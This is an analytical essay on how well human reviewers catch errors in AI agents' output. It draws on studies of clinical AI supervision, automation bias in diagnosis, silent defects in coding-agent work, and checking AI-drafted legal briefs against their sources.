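In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults in Boston chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat through a shared screen, because this version told patients which diagnoses they might want to discuss with their doctor, and a review after the chat would have been too late to stop a harmful suggestion. The doctor had to interrupt if someone was at risk of harm, the chat seriously distressed the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

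The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three cases: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. They also talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed.

No stops in 100 chats is encouraging but compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3 per cent. The study also left out pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster model because the original responded too slowly, so each model was tested in only about 50 chats. Such changes are one reason to log the model version with every decision.

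Live supervision on this scale saves no labour. One doctor watched the chat and another saw the patient as usual, which makes sense for a first trial but not for a clinic that is short of doctors. Supervisors said they mainly observed, the kind of work Bainbridge thought people could not do attentively for long.

The doctor who saw the patient was supposed to read the transcript and summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they reported that they had not had the chance. Staff had to store each transcript securely and e-mail it, which took time, and the appointment went ahead whether or not the doctor had read it. Some doctors also complained that the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once. A useful document may go unread if it arrives at the wrong time and the next step can go ahead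 without the reviewer's response.

*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a less demanding form of live supervision, used in the medical chat service of the French health insurer Alan. Patients could choose to talk to Mo, an agent built from several language models. Mo's replies went straight to the patient, and a general practitioner had to rate each one within 15 minutes. The doctor could hide a reply or stop Mo for the rest of the conversation. At the end, the doctor had to review the whole exchange and write to the patient personally.

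In a three-week randomised experiment in autumn 2024, Alan offered Mo in 474 of 926 eligible conversations, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it. Doctors rated 95 per cent of Mo's 1,265 messages positively and 45 messages as poor, and they hid 3. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation. The paper reports no harm from the hidden messages, but Lizée and colleagues acknowledge that three weeks is too short to reveal rare accidents. Alan funded the study and employs most of its authors.

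A doctor reviewed every message, but patients received Mo's replies without waiting for approval. In conversations where Alan had offered Mo, patients typically replied in about a minute, so 15 minutes left time for many more exchanges before the doctor's first rating. A doctor who hid a reply might be hiding advice that the patient had already read. This may be acceptable for questions about a rash, since the doctor writes to the patient at the end anyway. Lizée and colleagues do not explain what happens if a doctor misses the deadline, but the patient would already have the reply, just as if the doctor had approved it.

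Vedadi and colleagues argue that live supervision makes such services depend on how many clinicians are available at the time, and that asynchronous review removes this bottleneck. A patient can give a history at midnight and a doctor can review it the next morning. But a doctor still has to read every case before the patient receives any advice, so asynchronous review spreads the work over the day without removing it, and the patient has to wait.

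### Reading an agent's record of its own work

g-AMIE's reviewers could check a note against a conversation. Many agents leave a less readable record, called a *trace*, which lists the steps they took and their stated reasons, often with screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to find out whether such traces help people notice errors. The tasks were everyday web searches, so the results apply only indirectly to medicine, law and finance.

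The first study used Magentic-UI, an agent that shows its plan, describes each action and asks permission before irreversible ones. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

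For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a *specification*, which listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly judged 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. However, each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and the specification took the longest to use. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent can still misread a page while carrying it out.

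The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface built around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and both requirements and assumptions linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
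| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with either interface. The two additional correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. For the review threshold, this means the new interface may have shortened reviews and reduced wrong rejections, but it did not improve detection. Both gains are uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

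The ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. If a renewal agent ticks "kidney function checked", it is only repeating its own claim, so the clinician still needs to see the test result and its date.

### Designing a gate for the reviewer

These studies support putting the original evidence beside the summary. One of g-AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Someone who read only the note would have found the reasoning consistent, because the omission was visible only by checking the transcript. All ten doctors who helped design the cockpit wanted easy access to the transcript. Similarly, a lawyer checking a brief needs the passage from the judgment, and an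 investigator needs the transactions behind an alert.

The case for showing assumptions is more tentative. Participants in the second interface study praised the displayed assumptions, and two used them to find errors. A renewal agent might state that it assumed the patient still takes the dose in last year's record, giving the clinician one specific thing to check. But an agent can list only the assumptions it has identified, and some participants in the third study suspected that a very short list was incomplete.

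It also seems wise to ask for approval in small units. Mo's doctors rated one reply at a time, and some of Magentic-UI's users wanted to return to a faulty step, correct it and let the agent continue. When an agent delivers a large piece of work, people look for shortcuts. The software developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Units can also be too small, since a reviewer who has to approve every click will soon stop reading. A reasonable unit is the smallest item with consequences of its own, such as one prescription or one closed alert, so it's a bad idea to let reviewers approve forty renewals with one button.

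Finally, rejecting an output should take no more effort than approving it. Mo's doctors could approve a reply with one click, but hiding one meant taking over the conversation. They rated 45 messages as poor but hid only 3. The others may have been merely clumsy, or some doctors may have been reluctant to take on the extra work; the reason is unclear from the figures. Many ordinary procedures could also discourage rejection, such as a form that requires written reasons only when the clinician rejects a draft. None of these studies varied the effort of rejecting, so the size of the effect is unknown. A clinic could measure it by removing the form for half of its reviewers and comparing how many drafts each group rejects and how many of those are wrong.

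## How often reviewers catch the agent's errors

Making a draft easy to reject helps only if the reviewer notices that it is wrong. Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice by showing professionals faulty AI output and counting how many accept it. The results vary widely with the task, but in several experiments reviewers missed more than half the errors.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

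In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, made some of the suggestions wrong, and presented them as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, according to Sánchez's review, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent.

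Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the same radiologists would have rated the difficult images without one.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes an older study of real care in which clinicians did better. Software had wrongly read patients' heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and clinicians accepted the reading in about a quarter of cases. Even so, one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

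### Wrong advice from language models

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of the same problem with ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions, and those given flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports a difference of about 14 percentage points.

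The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so it shows only that bad advice is worse than good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were with no AI.

Reviewing a draft that is ready to send is closer to supervising an agent. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, and doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty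 drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to send drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. That is somewhat reassuring, but they may have edited the drafts without catching the errors. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's notes also edited heavily, and their changes seldom improved the diagnosis.

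Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied errors that the AI made by itself. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 of the 260 consultations, picked at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

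The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see it. In 29 of these (57 per cent), the doctor's first diagnosis repeated the error. In the other consultations, the assistant ran without showing doctors its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of these, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40 per cent). The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

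The 40 per cent matters because it separates automation bias from the detection rate. Doctors and language models evidently find some of the same cases misleading. Automation bias covers only the extra mistakes reviewers make because they saw the suggestion, but mistakes they would have made alone also lower the detection rate. Even without automation bias, a clinic's reviewers would still miss many errors in hard cases. The study was small, and its authors include someone from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

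### Silent defects in an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), reviewers supervised a coding agent that did the whole task. Each of the 36 participants, who all had at least basic knowledge of Python, used the agent for six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed an automatic check in another two. In the remaining two, it produced a *silent defect*, code that passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

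Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. A law firm that asked its lawyers how sure they were about a brief would therefore learn little about whether they had found its mistakes.

Most of the participants did review the agent's work, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they went beyond the compulsory check. In 23, however, they did only something general, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that would expose the agent's error in 35 tasks, but in five of those they looked at the evidence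 and did not recognise what it meant.

Skill in the subject mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though those groups had only six and seven people respectively. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

The 39 per cent figure is a poor guide to clinics or banks. The tasks were short and artificial, one participant said they felt low-stakes, and success varied from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. A pharmacist who could lose a licence may well check more carefully. The pattern of failure is more likely to apply there, because professionals also rely on partial checks. A citation checker may confirm that a case exists without establishing that it supports the lawyer's argument, and a prescription renewal can pass an interaction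 check even though the dose is wrong for the patient's kidneys. Participants could also run the code, whereas an investigator reviewing a closed money-laundering alert usually has no equivalent test.

### Why reviewers miss errors

#### Fluent presentation

Language models make mistakes in well-formed sentences, which gives a reader few signs that anything is wrong. Speech-recognition software often garbles words, which tends to make its errors easier to spot. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the reader has to realise that something is missing.

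This evidence is indirect. A doctor correcting dictation also remembers what was said, and none of these experiments tested the same error in both fluent and clumsy prose. How hard the output is to check may matter just as much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to a system more when its output was harder to verify.

#### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. Volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

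Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among professionals in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital screening service. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancers, and they missed 12 per cent.

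The size of the effect may differ for legal briefs, because reading one is not a visual search. If the effect does carry over, most of the experiments above overstate how well reviewers would do at work, because the researchers used far more errors than a good agent would make. Vigilance may also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

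The prevalence effect does not make a more accurate agent more dangerous overall. In a hypothetical example, an agent's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent and, as a result, the reviewer's detection rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent. The reviewer then misses 5 errors in a thousand outputs, down from 30. However, reading those thousand outputs now stops only 5 errors instead of 70, so each review is worth much less.

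#### Time pressure

The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly. Rosbach and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2024), with 28 people trained in pathology. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct first judgement in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

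In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, and people who understand the problem may have more reason to keep working on it, so the difference does not show that the others would have succeeded with five more minutes. A minimum reading time might therefore slow reviewers down without improving what they find.

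#### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's worry that operators lose skills they no longer use now has some support from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

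This before-and-after comparison had no control group. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The doctors were also experienced, and a drop over a few months could reflect a temporary change in attention when the highlights were missing rather than a lasting loss of skill. Sánchez therefore classes the finding as a signal from a single study that others need to test.

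In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, using the software raised the share of examinations that found adenomas from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for this gain if the software is always available. But a reviewer supervising the software needs unaided skill to catch its errors.

### Judging before seeing the answer

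One remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the agent's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of slowing people down in *To trust or to think* (2021), using an online task of choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with these three designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. They still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

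Results from medicine are mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors each diagnosed five rare blood disorders from real hospital records. They answered first on their own, again after seeing ten suggestions from a language model, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. The suggestions helped less experienced doctors but did not significantly help specialists. When the list did not contain the right diagnosis, the doctors' accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell, so answering on their own first did not fully protect them from the model's errors. Because every doctor followed the same order, the study cannot show whether seeing the list first would have been worse.

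In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians to compare judging before seeing the AI's advice with judging after. Clinicians scored higher with the AI than with conventional resources in both orders, and the order made little difference. The trial measured overall performance rather than the detection of planted errors, so it does not establish whether judging first protects against bad advice.

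Judging a case before seeing the AI's suggestion also has a drawback when the AI is right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a theory, but hardly at all if they came later. Someone who has already settled on a diagnosis may dismiss good advice as well as bad.

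Forming an independent judgement before seeing an agent's work can take as long as doing the task. An investigator can decide whether an alert looks suspicious before opening the agent's recommendation. It is impractical for a lawyer to write a brief just to review one, but the lawyer could list the leading cases from memory before reading the draft. This kind of partial judgement seems promising, though none of these experiments tested it.

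### Explanations

Reviewers might also catch more errors if the system explained its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tested different kinds of explanation with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

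| What the radiologists saw | Share of cases GPT-4 got right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They followed correct diagnoses at least as often, and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Both may have contributed to the gain.

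The researchers tried to separate these influences. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the model was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. However, this restriction also removed the cases where the format could have made the most difference, so neither result is decisive.

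The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. This is plausible, but the model was wrong on more cases in the list format, and those cases may have been harder for the radiologists too. The results still give hospitals a reason to test such lists on their own staff before relying on them as a safeguard.

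Studies of other explanations have also had inconsistent results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that such explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Training, feedback and targeted prompts

Training alone does not remove the problem. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, and flawed suggestions still misled them. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 doctors, also had no untrained group, so it could measure the effect of access to a model but not the effect of the training.

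Feedback on a person's own misses may work better than general warnings. Halfway through the study in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw the true results for their first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. Their average confidence hardly changed, but their checks were more often relevant to the task. Practice could explain part of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

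*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group that ran the ChatGPT trial, tested a cue shown to doctors during review. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors were randomly assigned to see the recommendations alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case, based on the average of three other language models' scores. Doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

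This is one of the more encouraging results, because the prompt showed doctors where to look and took little time. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the coloured rating together, so it is unclear which helped. Half of the cases also contained errors, and a rating that is accurate for planted mistakes may be less reliable for the subtler ones that models make. A green rating on a wrong recommendation could easily make a reviewer less careful.

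Simply urging people to look for contrary evidence has a weaker record. Sánchez notes that attempts to correct doctors' thinking habits have helped inconsistently, partly because many diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge. A doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous in kidney failure will not find the problem by thinking harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 26 of the 28 repaired defects were fixed after a check for a specific risk in the task. So "What would the kidney test show if this dose were wrong?" is probably a better prompt than "Are you sure?", although no trial here compared the two.

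### Whether the pair does better than either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did considerably better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Pairs also tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was.

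A little algebra helps to explain this last result. Suppose an agent is right with probability *a*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of its errors but spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs. Together they are right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*,

which exceeds *a* only if *f* < *d*(1 − *a*)/*a*. If the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the errors and the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer improves accuracy by spoiling fewer than 10 per cent of the correct outputs. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit is about 2 per cent. A reviewer who used to improve the results can therefore start to make them worse as the agent improves, without becoming any less careful.

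Later medical trials had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between assisted doctors and the AI assistant alone, so they do not claim that the two did better together.

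These comparisons probably favour the models. Written cases set out the relevant facts, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to obtain them and may notice that a patient looks ill. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers in real screening than radiologists working without it, but the trial did not test the software alone.

The benefit may also depend on how hard the case is. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, the assistant raised accuracy by about 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 in the easiest. They defined difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors had performed, which exaggerates the contrast because some cases will have looked hard or easy partly by luck. Still, showing suggestions only when a doctor asks for them might avoid some harm in easy cases.

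A hospital deciding whether to keep an approval gate needs to compare the agent's performance with and without a reviewer. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that decision because it gives every error the same weight. The experiments above mostly score diagnoses as right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about whether reviewers are better at catching the most harmful errors.

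## Checking legal work against its sources

A lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted brief can look up every case it cites, checking that the case exists and that the quoted words appear in the judgment. These checks depend much less on the reviewer's instinct that something is wrong than reviewing a diagnosis does, because the person reviewing a diagnosis may have nothing to compare it with until the biopsy result arrives. However, a brief can pass both checks and still mislead the court.

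### Five levels of checking

The most basic check is whether the citation leads to a real decision with the name given. An agent can invent a case or attach a real reference number to the wrong name. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania filing in which the number given for one case belonged to another case, from New York.

*Quotation* is whether the quoted words appear in the decision, on the page cited.

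*Support* is whether the authority backs the statement the lawyer cites it for. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real federal rule allows 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph allows 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day paragraph would pass the first two checks and still be wrong. Support also depends on the authority's standing. A dissenting opinion or a ruling from another state may contain the right sentence without binding the court.

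*Currency* is whether the authority is still good law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 questions about Indian contract law, part of which had changed. ChatGPT gave confident wrong answers to 6.7 per cent of the questions, Perplexity to 15 per cent and Meta AI to 31.7 per cent. Meta AI often applied the old rules and rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

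Checking *completeness* means looking for authority that goes against the client and that the brief leaves out. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. Completeness is the hardest thing to check because the brief contains no citation to look up for a missing case.

### What software can check

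Without a language model, a database lookup can confirm whether a cited case exists, and a text comparison can check most quotations against their sources. To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers have long used *citators*, services that list later decisions citing the case and flag any that overrule it. A lawyer still has to read the flagged decision, because it may have overruled only a part of the case that the brief does not rely on.

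To check whether an authority supports an argument, someone has to read the authority and understand the argument. Liu and colleagues tested how far AI can help. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, inserted errors into half of them, and added statements that language models had written about cases. An agent based on GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors. It found 95 per cent of altered quotations and 83 per cent of misrepresented decisions, but only 53 per cent of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to obtain without a paid database.

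It also raised many false alarms. The published scores imply that only about 41 per cent of its warnings were correct, in a test where roughly a quarter of the citations contained errors. In a carefully written brief, a smaller share of its warnings would be correct. Such a checker can help a lawyer decide what to read first, but it missed too many errors for a lawyer to skip the citations it didn't flag.

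Models also tend to find support where there is none. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave ten models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case removed, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the right description was missing from the list, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six general language models chose a wrong description in 38 to 86 per cent of those passages. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30 per cent, but it also answered "none" in 26 per cent of the passages where the right description was available.

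Demir points out that a wrong citation is the more serious mistake because it can reach the court, while an unnecessary "none" means one extra lookup for a lawyer. Jev's caution may therefore be worth having. The general models ran on their lowest reasoning settings, and several were small and cheap, so stronger models might do better.

Checking for completeness is even harder to automate. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes pointing out omissions to the person who checks a summary of sworn testimony, which is feasible because the summary can be compared with the whole transcript. A brief would have to be compared with every court decision that might matter, so the lawyer has to do a new search and decide when to stop.

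### A brief with 30 authorities

Suppose an agent drafts a brief that cites 30 authorities. Without the agent, a lawyer would have needed 14 hours, including the time to find and read the cases. With it, the lawyer spends 3 hours on instructions and editing. The agent therefore saves 11 hours before anyone checks the sources. The checks might take this long (all the times are invented):

| Check | By hand | With software |
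|---|---|---|
| Existence | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Quotation | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Support | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Currency | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Completeness | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Total | 9.5 hours | 7.75 hours |

The time saved after checking by hand is an hour and a half. Software increases the saving to three and a quarter hours, but it mainly speeds up checks that were already quick. More than half the time spent checking by hand is spent reading the authorities to see whether they support the argument.

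The lawyer could easily lose that hour and a half, either because reading for support takes 13 minutes per authority instead of 10, or because three authorities turn out to be unusable and each takes half an hour to replace. A specialist who already knows 20 of the cases, and needs only two minutes for each, would finish the support check in 140 minutes, so the agent is more useful to that specialist than to a lawyer new to the field.

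A lawyer who confirms only that the cases exist spends half an hour checking and appears to save ten and a half hours. Large savings on a firm's timesheets may therefore mean that its lawyers are skipping checks. Although lawyers use sampling when they search thousands of documents for disclosure, checking only a few of the 30 cases would be risky because one false citation is enough for a sanction.

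Checking each brief may also be taking more work. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document than older models do, and that those cases are less well known. Other decisions had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Obscure cases may improve an argument, but a lawyer is less likely to know them already.

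### Whether checking cancels the gain

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that AI will often bring lawyers little or no net benefit. He says that as the tools save more time, the need to verify their output by hand rises correspondingly, because AI models cannot tell whether a statement is true, lawyers cannot see how the models reached it, and lawyers must stand by everything they submit. He calls this a hypothesis in a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*.

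The fullest reply is *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw. It argues that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so AI creates no new duty. It adds that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes, relies on studies of outdated or unsuitable tools, and overlooks how often lawyers make mistakes. It also says that many litigators do not read the cases they cite.

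A practitioner answered in the comments that it can take a long time to establish that a case does not exist, and that traditional research doesn't lead lawyers to invented cases. For legal research, this seems the better argument. Lawyers who find a case by reading it check along the way that it exists and, to a large extent, that it supports their point. When an agent gives them a finished paragraph, they have to do that reading separately, which adds some work to their existing duty to verify.

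Slaw is more convincing about other kinds of work. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly says that low-stakes tasks need light checking and core legal work needs heavy checking. For example, a lawyer who asks AI to shorten their own letter can see at once whether the result is right.

Yuvaraj also doubts that automated checking solves the problem. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, his paper concludes that the checker may have the same flaws as the tool it checks. This worry is reasonable for a model that judges whether a source supports a claim, but not for a lookup that checks whether a case exists.

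Neither side has timed lawyers both drafting and checking a brief. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites evidence that language models help law students draft faster, but checking the draft also takes time. A firm could find out whether the agent saves time on its own work by recording how long its lawyers take to produce a fully checked brief with and without it.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

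The best-known error rates for AI legal research tools are more than two years old. In 2024, several publishers advertised tools that search a database of real documents and write an answer from what they find, and some claimed that this eliminated invented content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), which Yuvaraj also relies on, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The products made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone, but far more than the advertising suggested. Slaw's complaint about unsuitable tools does not apply to this study, because publishers had built them for lawyers.

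A later evaluation was more favourable. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT, three specialised legal tools and a control group of lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. LawNext (2025) reports that all four AI products scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of each other. One of the vendors, Alexi, announced through Business Wire that its product was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 71 per cent for the lawyers.

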